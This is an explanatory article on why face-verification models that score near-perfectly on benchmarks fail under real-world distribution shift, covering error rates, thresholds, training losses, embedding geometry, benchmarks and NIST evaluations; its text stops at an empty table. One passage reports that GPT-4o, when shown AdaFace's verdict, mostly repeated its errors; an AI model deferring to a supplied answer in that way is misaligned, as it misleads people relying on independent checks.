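# Distribution shift in deployed face verification: why models that pass benchmarks fail on real images

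## How face verification works and what distribution shift means

Face verification is the automated comparison of two face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, border gates use it to match travellers to their passports, and banks and government agencies use it to check that people signing up online are using their own identity cards. The models behind these systems score very well on standard tests. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report accuracy above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used set of test photographs, though they also describe performance as still constrained when pose, lighting and expression vary freely. In ordinary use, an image may be dark, blurred or small, or come from a camera unlike any in the test, and then the same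 model can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. Machine-learning researchers call this difference between test conditions and conditions of use distribution shift.

### One attempt, from selfie to decision

When a customer opens a bank account from home, the bank's app may ask for a photograph of an identity card and then a selfie. The selfie is the probe (the new image presented to the system), and the portrait on the card is the reference. According to *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, the system scans the credential, cuts the portrait out of the scan, takes a live image with a phone or tablet, and compares the two. The images are unequal from the start, because the portrait may be years old and a printed portrait is of lower quality than the digital copy on a passport chip.

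When the user takes a selfie, the app may check whether it contains a face and whether the image is good enough, and ask for another if not. An attempt that yields no usable face image is called a failure to acquire and ends without a comparison.

If the image passes, a detector draws a box around the face. Alignment software then finds a few landmarks and rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a crowd-monitoring system, gives typical values of five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A sharp selfie and a scan of a tiny printed portrait therefore reach the next stage at the same size, but the scan has less detail.

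Next, a neural network converts each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in Drishti). Its training places images of one person close together and images of different people far apart. The system compares the two embeddings, x and y, by the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In some systems, such as the phone-locking one in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026), every embedding has length 1. Dividing by the lengths then has no effect, so the score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and it lies between −1 and 1. If each embedding had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

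The last step compares this similarity score with a threshold, and the system declares a match if the score is at or above it. The system's owner picks the threshold as a matter of policy, and its value is meaningful only within that system. In the NIST slides, two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart score 7438.78 with one company's algorithm and 0.383 with another's, and both scores indicate a strong match. Thresholds can differ even when systems use the same kind of score. Drishti and *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, both apply cosine similarity to embeddings from ArcFace, a common type of face model, but Drishti uses a threshold of 0.72 and *City Sentinel* uses 0.35. Drishti's developers chose theirs on 200 pairs of images, to balance missed matches against wrong ones.

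### Two error rates and a threshold

Choosing a threshold requires scored pairs of images that are already known to show the same person (genuine pairs) or different people (impostor pairs). Impostors in such tests are normally "zero-effort". Mansfield and Wayman (2002) define these in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* as people who present their own face as if it were the enrolled one, with no attempt at disguise.

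The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that the system rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that it accepts. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST's report on its tests of commercial algorithms, define both as functions of the threshold T. In words:

FNMR(T) = genuine scores below T / all genuine scores

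FMR(T) = impostor scores at or above T / all impostor scores

In an invented example, ten genuine scores are 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.57, 0.48 and 0.36. Ten impostor scores are 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.02 and −0.05. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

| Threshold | Genuine pairs below it (FNMR) | Impostor pairs at or above it (FMR) | Accuracy over all 20 pairs |
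|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 85% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 85% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 85% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 85% |

Accuracy is 85% in every row, although the first setting lets in three impostors out of ten and the last lets in none. Accuracy also depends on the mix of genuine and impostor pairs. If only one attempt in a thousand came from an impostor, a system that accepted everybody would be 99.9% accurate. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can describe an algorithm's accuracy, and that the standard report plots FMR against FNMR.

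Testers usually fix the FMR first and then report the resulting FNMR. They sort the impostor scores and set the threshold so that only the permitted share lies at or above it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover identity checks for US government services, require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and an FNMR of 1 in 100 or better for 1:1 comparison. Checking limits this strict takes many pairs. LFW has 3,000 impostor pairs, and *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, points out that on average fewer than one of them would be accepted as a match at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

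The FMR also depends on how impostors are paired. The FRVT report pairs them without regard to sex or age in its tests on visa photographs, but pairs people of the same sex in its tests on police mugshots. Two men of the same age and origin tend to look more alike than two people drawn at random, so a threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on random pairs will usually give a higher FMR on matched pairs.

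Neither the FMR nor the FNMR includes failures to acquire, which are attempts that yield no usable image. Mansfield and Wayman separate errors per comparison, which these two rates measure, from errors per transaction, which customers experience. If 5% of attempts yield no usable image and the FNMR is 2%, a genuine customer fails on 5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9% of single attempts. A strict quality check at capture lowers the FNMR but raises the failure-to-acquire rate. Tests on stored photographs miss this increase because they do not measure rejections by the camera, as Grother and colleagues note in the NIST slides.

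Retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 6.9% failure rate, would all fail about 3 times in 10,000, but attempts made minutes apart share the same face and often the same light. Greg Fiumara, who leads NIST's fingerprint evaluations, describes in *A Tale of Two Errors* how one airport kiosk after another failed to match his face to his passport photograph. He got through at a corner kiosk, where less light reflected off his shaved head.

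### One-to-one and one-to-many

Everything so far concerns verification (1:1), where the system compares a probe with one reference. Face identification (1:N) compares a probe with a gallery of N enrolled people and returns the closest candidates. Drishti and City Sentinel are 1:N systems.

Verification and 1:N search use most of the same technology. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat verification as a watch-list search with a list of length one. False positives are more likely in a longer search, however, because the system makes N comparisons and any of them can be wrong. If every comparison had an independent FMR of 1 in 10,000, a search of 1,000 strangers would return at least one false match about 9.5% of the time, and a search of 50,000 would return five on average. For this reason, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* set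 a separate limit for 1:N of at most one false positive in 1,000 searches, and require a manual review before a 1:N result can block an enrolment.

Some evidence from 1:N systems also applies to verification. A blurred probe that scores low against its true match in a gallery would probably score low against the same photograph in a 1:1 check. False alarm rates do not carry over as directly, because they depend on the size of the gallery. According to the NIST slides, some 1:N algorithms also stabilise their false alarm rates, so the simple arithmetic above does not hold for them.

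### What distribution shift means here

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the formal definition. Shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between two stages:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

They call the second stage "test", meaning the environment where the classifier will work. In face verification, x is a pair of images and y is the true answer, "same person" or "different people". For a deployed system, the first stage includes both the training data and the test data, because the threshold and the published error rates come from the test data.

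The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x | y) × P(y), where P(x | y) describes what genuine pairs and impostor pairs look like, and P(y) gives the shares of genuine and impostor attempts. This split is useful for telling the forms of shift apart because FNMR depends only on what genuine pairs look like, and FMR only on what impostor pairs look like.

**The share of impostors can change** between testing and deployment. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls it label shift. It doesn't change FMR or FNMR, but it changes how likely an acceptance or rejection is to be correct. Suppose a system with error rates exactly at the NIST limits receives a million attempts. If 1 attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, about 91% of the people it rejects are honest customers. If 10% of attempts come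 from impostors, that figure falls to about 8%, and the expected number of impostors who get through rises from 0.1 to 10. The calculation assumes that impostors resemble those in the test, which isn't true of a person who borrows a sister's passport. In the NIST slides, two leading algorithms match one of the presenters, Mei Ngan, with her sister at thresholds that fewer than 1 in a million ordinary impostor pairs would reach.

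**Changed images.** Light, blur, resolution, occlusion (something covering part of the face) and the camera all alter P(x | y). Even official photographs can differ widely, as two of NIST's test sets show. The visa photographs in the FRVT report have generally excellent pose and an average of 69 pixels between the eyes. The border photographs are taken under time pressure by an attendant who points a camera at travellers. Heads tilt and turn, strong light from behind leaves faces underexposed, some faces are partly out of frame, and the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart. Underexposure also affects people with dark skin more, because dark skin reflects less light and many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, so a photograph can lose detail that the algorithm needs, according to the NIST slides.

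Researchers disagree on what to call this form. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) would class it as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve that term for problems in which the input causes the answer. In verification, the person's identity causes the photograph, so under their scheme a change in P(x | y) alone counts as concept shift. Under either name, the error rates can change even if the threshold does not.

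**Changed processing.** The software that prepares photographs for the network can change even when the photographs don't, for instance when an update introduces a detector that crops faces more loosely. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, an influential early model whose developers raised its accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% by adding an alignment step, which removed about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42% of overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment, although these shares depend on which detectors are compared. Some changes do little harm. In *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025) cropped, shrank and compressed portraits to fit in a printed barcode, and found that algorithms could still verify them with very high accuracy.

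Faces age after the reference photograph is taken, which lowers genuine scores and so raises the FNMR. Children change fastest. According to the NIST slides, recognition often fails between photographs taken at about 12 and 22, but rarely between 22 and 32. A new user population can also raise the FMR. The slides report that, even with well-made photographs, an algorithm's FMR can vary a thousandfold between demographic groups, while its FNMR varies roughly threefold. They attribute the false matches to groups poorly covered in the algorithm's training. A company that reuses a threshold from one country in another may see no rise in complaints even if false matches increase, because impostors who are accepted have no reason to report the error.

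These forms of shift often occur together. An app that launches in a new country has to handle new faces, cheaper phones and different indoor lighting all at once. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* require tests in conditions "substantially similar" to those of use, and treat the devices people are expected to have as part of the user base.

### Deliberate attack is a separate problem

An attacker may also hold a printed photograph up to the camera or wear a silicone mask, which specialists call a presentation attack. Other attackers feed a forged video into the app in place of the camera's output, submit a passport photograph that blends two people's faces, or alter an image too slightly for a person to notice. These attacks also shift the distribution in the formal sense, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention adversarial problems as a common source of shift. Unlike poor lighting, an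 attacker searches for inputs on which the system fails and changes tactics when a defence appears. An FMR measured on zero-effort impostors therefore does not estimate how often attacks succeed. In addition to limiting the FMR, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* require remote systems to run attack detection that lets through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks in testing.

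## Theory: how a changed image moves the similarity score

The effect of a dark or blurred image on the similarity score depends on the training loss, because training determines where a face model places each embedding. The loss is a number, computed for each training image, that is high when the model does badly, and training adjusts the network to lower it. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the loss that much later work builds on. In *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026) still describe ArcFace and the closely related CosFace as the de facto standard.

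### The ArcFace loss

The training set contains many photographs of each person. Alongside the network, training produces one vector per person, called a class centre, which acts as the typical direction of that person's embeddings. For an image of person y, the loss is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

- θ_j is the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of person j, so θ_y is the angle to the right person's centre.
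- The sum Σ runs over everybody else in the training set.
- m is the margin, an extra angle that makes the task harder. Deng, Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5 radians, or about 29°.
- s is a scaling factor, set to 64. Cosines only run from −1 to 1, and without scaling the fraction could never get close to 1 when there are thousands of people in the sum.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right person after the margin is added to the angle. Suppose an embedding lies 40° from the right centre and 70° from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, that probability would be almost exactly 1, and the image would contribute nothing more to training. With the margin, 40° counts as about 69°, the probability drops to about 0.80, and training keeps pulling the embedding towards its centre. The loss therefore rewards tight groups of embeddings with wide gaps between them.

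Deng, Guo and colleagues trained their main model on aligned crops from a cleaned collection of 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. After training, they discarded the centres and kept only the network. With a smaller training set, photographs in LFW were on average 28° from their own person's centre, while the nearest other person's centre was on average 67° away. Differences in pose and age widened the angles between genuine pairs, which moved the best threshold and made the genuine and impostor groups overlap more. The loss does not determine where an embedding should go when the image no longer shows who the person is.

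### What the length of an embedding reveals

An embedding has a length as well as a direction. The length, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the embedding's numbers. ArcFace divides each embedding by its length during training, and the cosine score does the same at matching time. The raw embeddings (24, 32) and (7.2, 9.6) have lengths of 40 and 12, but both become (0.6, 0.8), so they give identical results in every later step.

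The discarded embedding length tends to fall as image quality falls. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.52 between embedding length and a general-purpose image-quality score on 1,534 training images. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to strengthen this link. In that model, images with lengths near 15 showed no face or a very noisy one, and as lengths rose from 20 to 40, faces went from turned, blurred or covered to frontal and clear.

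Length is still only a rough guide, since a correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation. *FunFace* (2026) compares the lengths of AdaFace embeddings with three predictors of how useful an image is for matching, and finds that images with long embeddings vary widely in usefulness. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) reports that blur, occlusion or unusual lighting can lengthen an embedding, so that an unidentifiable face gets a high quality score.

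### How MagFace and AdaFace use length in training

MagFace replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the length a, and adds a second term:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m(a))) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m(a))) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ] + λ·g(a)

In Meng and colleagues' best reported setting, λ is 35 and the margin m(a) rises linearly from 0.40 at length 10 to 0.80 at length 110. The function g(a) = 1/a + a/110² falls as the embedding gets longer. A longer embedding therefore lowers the second term, but its larger margin raises the first. This increase is small for an image close to its own centre, so the best length is long. For an image far from its centre, the increase is larger and the best length is shorter.

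Meng and colleagues prove that, if the angles are held fixed, exactly one embedding length minimises the training loss for each image, and that this length grows as the image gets closer to its own class centre and further from the others. The proof does not guarantee what length the network will produce for a kind of bad image that was missing from training.

AdaFace uses length differently, to decide how much a hard image should count. A training image is hard if it lies far from its own centre. It may be a clear face at an unusual angle, which is worth learning from. It may also be a smear with no identity left in it, in which case the network can only lower the loss by picking up on irrelevant features such as clothing colour or image resolution. Kim and colleagues first convert the length to a standard scale:

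q = 0.33 × (‖x‖ − average length) / standard deviation of lengths

They limit q to the range from −1 to 1, and then replace cos(θ_y + m) in the ArcFace loss with

cos(θ_y − m·q) − m·q − m

For the shortest embeddings (q = −1), the loss is the same as ArcFace. At average length (q = 0), it is the same as CosFace, which subtracts the margin from the cosine. For the longest (q = 1), the angular margin becomes negative. This change in margin multiplies an image's gradient by sin(θ_y − m·q) / sin θ_y. With the paper's setting of m = 0.4, a hard image 120° from its centre has a multiplier of 1.15 if its embedding is very long and 0.70 if it is very short. For an easier image at 60°, the two values swap.

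Kim and colleagues criticise MagFace for giving too little weight to images that are hard but clear. Both methods still compare a pair of images by cosine, so the length of an embedding has no direct effect on the score. A service that wants to use the length must read it separately, as an image quality score. *TransFIRA+* (2026) instead produces a quality score by training a predictor of how close an image will lie to its own person's centre, relative to other people's centres. The prediction is specific to one model, since networks can differ in which images they handle well.

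### Why genuine scores fall and impostor scores can rise

Blur, darkness and low resolution remove the fine detail that distinguishes one person from another. The reference embedding stays fixed while the probe's embedding moves away from it, so the genuine score falls. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) demonstrates this by degrading LFW photographs step by step and comparing each with its original. In the same experiment, the scores between degraded photographs of different people rise towards 1.0, the score of two identical images.

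*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on its finding that unrecognisable faces gather in one place, rather than scattering along the boundaries between people as the researchers had expected. The team corrupted a tenth of 10,000 faces with blur, low resolution, rotation or occlusion, then grouped all the embeddings by distance. One cluster of unrecognisable faces was more than a hundred times larger than any other cluster. Ordinary photographs from a face-detection data set produced a similar cluster, which mixed dark, blurred and covered faces.

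The cluster formed early in training, although the training set had no unrecognisable faces, and it appeared in models with different losses, training data and network designs. The team conjecture, but did not prove, that it arises because face recognition depends on very fine distinctions, and heavy damage pushes an image outside the range where the model can make them.

The likely error depends on whether one or both images are poor. Averaged over ten training runs, the unrecognisable images in the cluster were about as close to one another as two photographs of the same person, and about as far from clear faces as photographs of two different people. Comparing a poor probe with a clear reference therefore tends to cause a false non-match, while comparing two poor images of different people can cause a false match. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* reports the same pattern in IJB-A, a harder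 test set than LFW. The lowest-scoring genuine pairs mostly combined a good image with a poor one, and the highest-scoring impostor pairs were all between poor images. For someone opening a bank account in a dim room, the main risk is rejection, unless the portrait on the card is also barely legible.

A simplified model shows how one movement can cause both errors. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points to the centre of the cluster, and write a degraded embedding as

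x = c·u + √(1 − c²)·v

where v, also of length 1 and at right angles to u, holds the identity, and c measures the pull of the cluster. Suppose that a clear reference has no component along u and scores 0.70 against v, and that the v vectors of two strangers are at right angles to each other.

| Pull c | Same person: degraded probe, clear reference | Two strangers: both images degraded |
|---|---|---|
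| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

In practice, damage also alters v, so real genuine scores would probably fall faster than this.

Two of the team's results suggest that the shared component does harm. They removed the part along u from every embedding and tested the model on IJB-C, a collection of celebrity photographs and video frames, averaging several images per person. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the FNMR fell from 11.4% to 6.4%. They also tested single images, counting a pair as a non-match whenever either image lay too close to the cluster. Although this rule can also reject genuine pairs, the FNMR at the same FMR fell from 45.4% to 18.9%. The likely reason is that impostor pairs of poor images had been forcing the threshold up, and rejecting them allowed it to come down. At a looser FMR of 1 in 1,000, where a few such pairs matter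 less, the FNMR fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%.

*Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) found that some faces in a very low-resolution data set lay close to the cluster of unrecognisable faces even though they were only hard to recognise.

### A worked example with two distributions

The effect of these movements depends on the threshold. In a hypothetical system, genuine and impostor scores are both normally distributed. Genuine scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and impostor scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The owner wants an FMR of 0.01%. In a normal distribution, 0.01% of values lie more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 0.05 + 3.72 × 0.08, or about 0.348. This is 3.5 standard deviations below the genuine mean,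 so the FNMR is about 0.02%. The table shows what happens if one of the distributions moves and the threshold stays the same.

| Scores in use | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Genuine mean falls to 0.45, deviation rises to 0.12 | 20% | 0.01% |
| Impostor mean rises to 0.12 | 0.02% | 0.22% |

In the second row, the genuine mean is only 0.85 standard deviations above the threshold, so about one honest customer in five fails. In the third row, the impostor mean rises by 0.07, less than one standard deviation. The threshold is then 2.84 standard deviations above the impostor mean instead of 3.72, and the FMR rises about 22-fold. The increase is so large because strict thresholds are far out in the tail of the impostor scores, where a small shift changes the error rate by a large factor. If both shifts happened together, the owner could restore the original FMR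 by raising the threshold to about 0.418, but the system would then reject about 39% of honest customers.

A low overall FNMR can hide a high failure rate in poor conditions. If only 5% of genuine attempts came from poor conditions and one in five of those failed, the overall FNMR would be about 1%, roughly the limit in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

The example also assumes that each distribution moves as a whole and stays normal. The clustering results suggest that the impostor distribution can instead develop a second, smaller peak at high scores. Suppose one impostor pair in 1,000 consists of two unrecognisable images that score 0.8, and the rest score as before. The FMR rises elevenfold, but the average impostor score changes by less than 0.001, so a developer who monitored only the average would miss the increase.

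### What the general theory of shift can guarantee

Learning theory offers a more general result that assumes no particular shape of distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for any decision rule h,

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½·d(D_train, D_use) + λ

Here ε is the share of wrong decisions, under the original conditions or in use. For face verification, h is a rule that takes a pair of images and returns "match" or "no match", and H is the set of rules the model could have learned. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of image pairs, and that share can differ between the original conditions and use. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error under the two sets of conditions that any single rule in H achieves.

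To prove the bound, call that best rule h*. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds their rate in training by at most ½·d. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Error on the new images can be high for two reasons. If they differ from the old images in ways that affect the rules in H, d is large. If they have lost the identity altogether, no rule can do well on them, so λ is large and more training on clear faces will not help. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related divergence without knowing who is in the pictures, by training a classifier to tell the old images from the new ones and measuring how well it does.

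But the actual error may be far below the bound. Suppose every training pair is well lit and every pair in use is dark. If H contains two rules that agree on all the well-lit pairs and disagree on all the dark ones, then ½·d equals 1 and the bound is at least 100%, which is true of any model. The bound would be just as high if the darkness made no difference to the model's decisions. Because Ben-David and colleagues assume nothing about how the two sets of conditions are related, they can only bound the error relative to that of h*. λ also depends on the new data's true answers, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating a term of this kind usually takes at least some labelled data from the new conditions.

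A version of the bound for finite samples adds a term that grows with the complexity of H and shrinks with the number of unlabelled examples. If H has a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of one million and there are a million examples from each set of conditions, that term alone is above 21, although an error rate can never exceed 1. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image-classification tasks with deep networks and found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. Newer techniques tightened them greatly. Even a fairly tight bound on overall error could still miss a rise in FMR that matters for verification. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, the 22-fold rise in FMR in the worked example adds only about 0.1 percentage points to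 the share of wrong decisions.

Theory can explain why scores move and in which direction, but developers have to score pairs of images to measure how far. They need to know how much a given camera or light level shifts a given model's genuine scores, what the extreme tail of the impostor scores looks like, and how often the probe and reference are both of poor quality. Accuracy on clean photographs is a weak substitute for these measurements. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including AdaFace, and found that accuracy on clean photographs did not strongly track accuracy on corrupted ones.

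## Benchmarks: what near-perfect scores measure

The best-known accuracy figures for face verification come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. They ran an automatic face detector on photographs from online news stories and kept the faces it found. LFW has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, many of them politicians, athletes and entertainers. Only 1,680 of the 5,749 people have more than one image (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*). "In the wild" means that nobody staged the pictures for a face recognition test, but press photographers have good cameras and often good light, and detectors of that period found few faces turned far to the side.

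### How LFW produces a score

The standard test uses 6,000 pairs, half genuine and half impostor, in ten groups (folds) of 600. The tester finds the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on nine folds, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been tested once. The published score is the average of the ten accuracies.

The benchmark sets the threshold for each test pair using only other pairs from the same collection, with the same news sources and the same equal mix of genuine and impostor pairs. A bank has to set its threshold before it knows what cameras and lighting its customers will use.

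In the worked example with two distributions, the fixed threshold of 0.348 rejected 20% of honest customers when images were poor. A tester who followed the LFW procedure on the same images would move the threshold to about 0.22 and report about 97.8% accuracy. That figure would hide an FMR of about 1.7%, roughly 170 times the owner's limit.

### Why 99.8% no longer separates models

A model that scores 99.8% on 6,000 pairs makes 12 errors, and one that scores 99.85% makes 9. If the pairs were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 99.8% would make between 6 and 19 errors in about 95% of such tests, so a difference of three errors is weak evidence that one model is better.

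With so few errors left, a few photographs labeled with the wrong name could also affect the ranking. NIST had this problem on a larger scale. In 2019 it replaced its police mugshot collection with one that had more reliable identity labels, and Grother and colleagues report that the measured false non-match rates (FNMRs) fell substantially as a result.

LFW is even less useful for measuring strict false match rates (FMRs). It has only 3,000 impostor pairs, so the lowest nonzero FMR it can show is 1 in 3,000. *Face Recognition*, a set of slides (Grother, 2026), notes that Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for its Face ID phone lock. A model with a true FMR of one in a million and a model with a rate ten times higher would almost certainly both have a measured FMR of zero on LFW.

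In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) compared every LFW image with every other, which produced 242,257 genuine pairs and about 87 million impostor pairs from the same photographs. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a model trained with the AdaFace loss had an FNMR of 0.91%, and one trained with ArcFace had 1.14%. But the extra pairs add no new people. George W. Bush appears in 530 LFW photographs, which form 140,185 genuine pairs, or 58% of the total, so the FNMR depends heavily on how well a model recognises him.

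Those results come from tight crops of 112 by 112 pixels. When Sony and colleagues used looser crops of the same photographs, which measured 250 by 250 pixels and included the background, the FNMR rose to 23% for AdaFace and 67% for ArcFace.

### Harder test sets

Researchers have since built test sets that each make one condition harder. CFP-FP tests pose by comparing frontal photographs with profiles, using 7,000 images of 500 people. CFP-FF uses only frontal photographs of the same people, so any difference between a model's two scores comes from pose. CPLFW has 11,652 images of people from LFW in more varied poses.

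AgeDB-30 tests ageing with photographs of 440 people taken at least 30 years apart. CALFW also tests ageing, using people from LFW. In both CALFW and CPLFW, the two people in an impostor pair are of the same sex and race, so a model cannot use either to tell them apart. XQLFW keeps LFW's people and pairing scheme but degrades one image in each pair.

Each of these sets has about as many pairs as LFW, and papers usually report a single accuracy for each, so the sets can't measure strict false match rates either. They are still useful for comparing training methods. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same. Performance generally improved with more people in the training set, though the gains shrank beyond 100,000 people. With the number of people fixed, a deeper network made only a small difference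 on the sets that varied pose, age or quality.

IJB-B and IJB-C mix still photographs with video frames and have enough impostor pairs (8 million and 15.6 million) for stricter tests. Their standard protocols combine several images of a person before comparing, whereas a selfie check usually compares just two images. In the study of unrecognisable faces by Deng, Xiong and colleagues, the FNMR on IJB-C was about four times as high with single images as with averaged ones.

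IJB-S contains surveillance video and still photographs of 202 people. The faces in TinyFace average about 20 by 16 pixels, but the dataset is designed for 1:N search, so its usual scores do not include an FMR.

The table gives FNMRs from tests by Sony and colleagues. They report the share of genuine pairs accepted, so each FNMR here is 100% minus their figure. BLIP2 is a general vision model.

| Test set | FMR | AdaFace | ArcFace | BLIP2 |
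|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, all pairs, tight crops | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 21.2% |
| WebFace42M subset | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| IJB-B | 1 in 10,000 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| IJB-B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27.4% | 18.7% | 44.5% |
| IJB-C | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| IJB-C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 26.8% | 17.0% | 38.1% |
| IJB-S, stills only | 1 in 10,000 | 7.2% | 7.6% | 32.1% |
| IJB-S, stills only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.6% | 9.7% | 68.3% |

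The WebFace42M subset tests the models on new people in familiar kinds of photograph. It comes from the same web collection as the models' training images, but Sony and colleagues left out everyone who appeared in the training sets. Training pulls the embeddings of each person's images together, so a test that includes those people can understate a model's error rate. On this subset, AdaFace rejects 0.7% of genuine pairs, against about 5% on IJB-B and IJB-C.

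AdaFace beats ArcFace on every set at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, but ArcFace does better on the three sets with results at one in a million. At that stricter rate, the threshold accepts only 8 impostor pairs on IJB-B, about 16 on IJB-C and 2 on IJB-S, so a few mislabelled or illegible images could move it a long way. The models compared on these sets also had different training data, about 12 million images for AdaFace and 4 million for ArcFace, so the table does not show which loss is better. The IJB-S rows do not measure performance on surveillance video, because they compare only still photographs.

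### Specialised and general models

Sony and colleagues tested 35 openly available general vision models, trained on broad collections of images and text, without training them further on faces. Specialised face models beat all of them on every dataset. The gap was widest on the WebFace42M subset, where even the best general model, BLIP2, rejected half of the genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

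General models seem to rely more on what surrounds the face than specialised models do. When Sony and colleagues widened the LFW crops from 112 to 250 pixels, the FNMR of OpenCLIP, a general model, fell from 35% to 18%, while the specialised models got much worse. Combining scores from the two kinds of model sometimes helped. Adding BLIP2's score cut AdaFace's FNMR on IJB-C from 26.8% to 14.2% at an FMR of one in a million, but adding the score of CLIP, a weaker general model, raised AdaFace's FNMR on the IJB-S stills from 12.6% to 33.9%.

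The team also showed GPT-4o, a chatbot model that accepts images, 200 LFW pairs, half of which AdaFace had judged wrongly. When asked only whether the two images showed the same person, GPT-4o was right on all 200. When the prompt included AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation of it, GPT-4o was right on only 116, because it usually repeated AdaFace's mistakes. A service that uses such a model to check a face verifier's verdict should therefore leave that verdict out of the prompt. The perfect score may be partly due to LFW's use of public figures, whose photographs are common online.

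### NIST's continuing evaluation

Academic test sets are public, so developers can tune their models to them. NIST keeps its test images private and runs the software developers submit without inspecting how it works. It has published reports from its 1:1 evaluation, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), since 2017, and accepts one new algorithm from each developer every four months. Grother stresses that a result is not a certification.

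NIST's images come from government operations. The visa portraits are well made, and some are digitised paper prints. The webcam photographs from the border are taken in a hurry. NIST also uses mugshots and kiosk images. The mugshots show more than a million American adults in controlled conditions, with an average of 113 pixels between the eyes. Kiosks photograph travellers with no attendant present, and in many of these images the face tilts well down. Some kiosk images cut off part of the face or include other people in the background.

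Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) gives NIST's results as of 19 October 2026 for the company's own algorithm, one of the leaders at border control. It also gives the best other result and the median across developers.

| Images compared | FMR | Neurotechnology's FNMR | Best other FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
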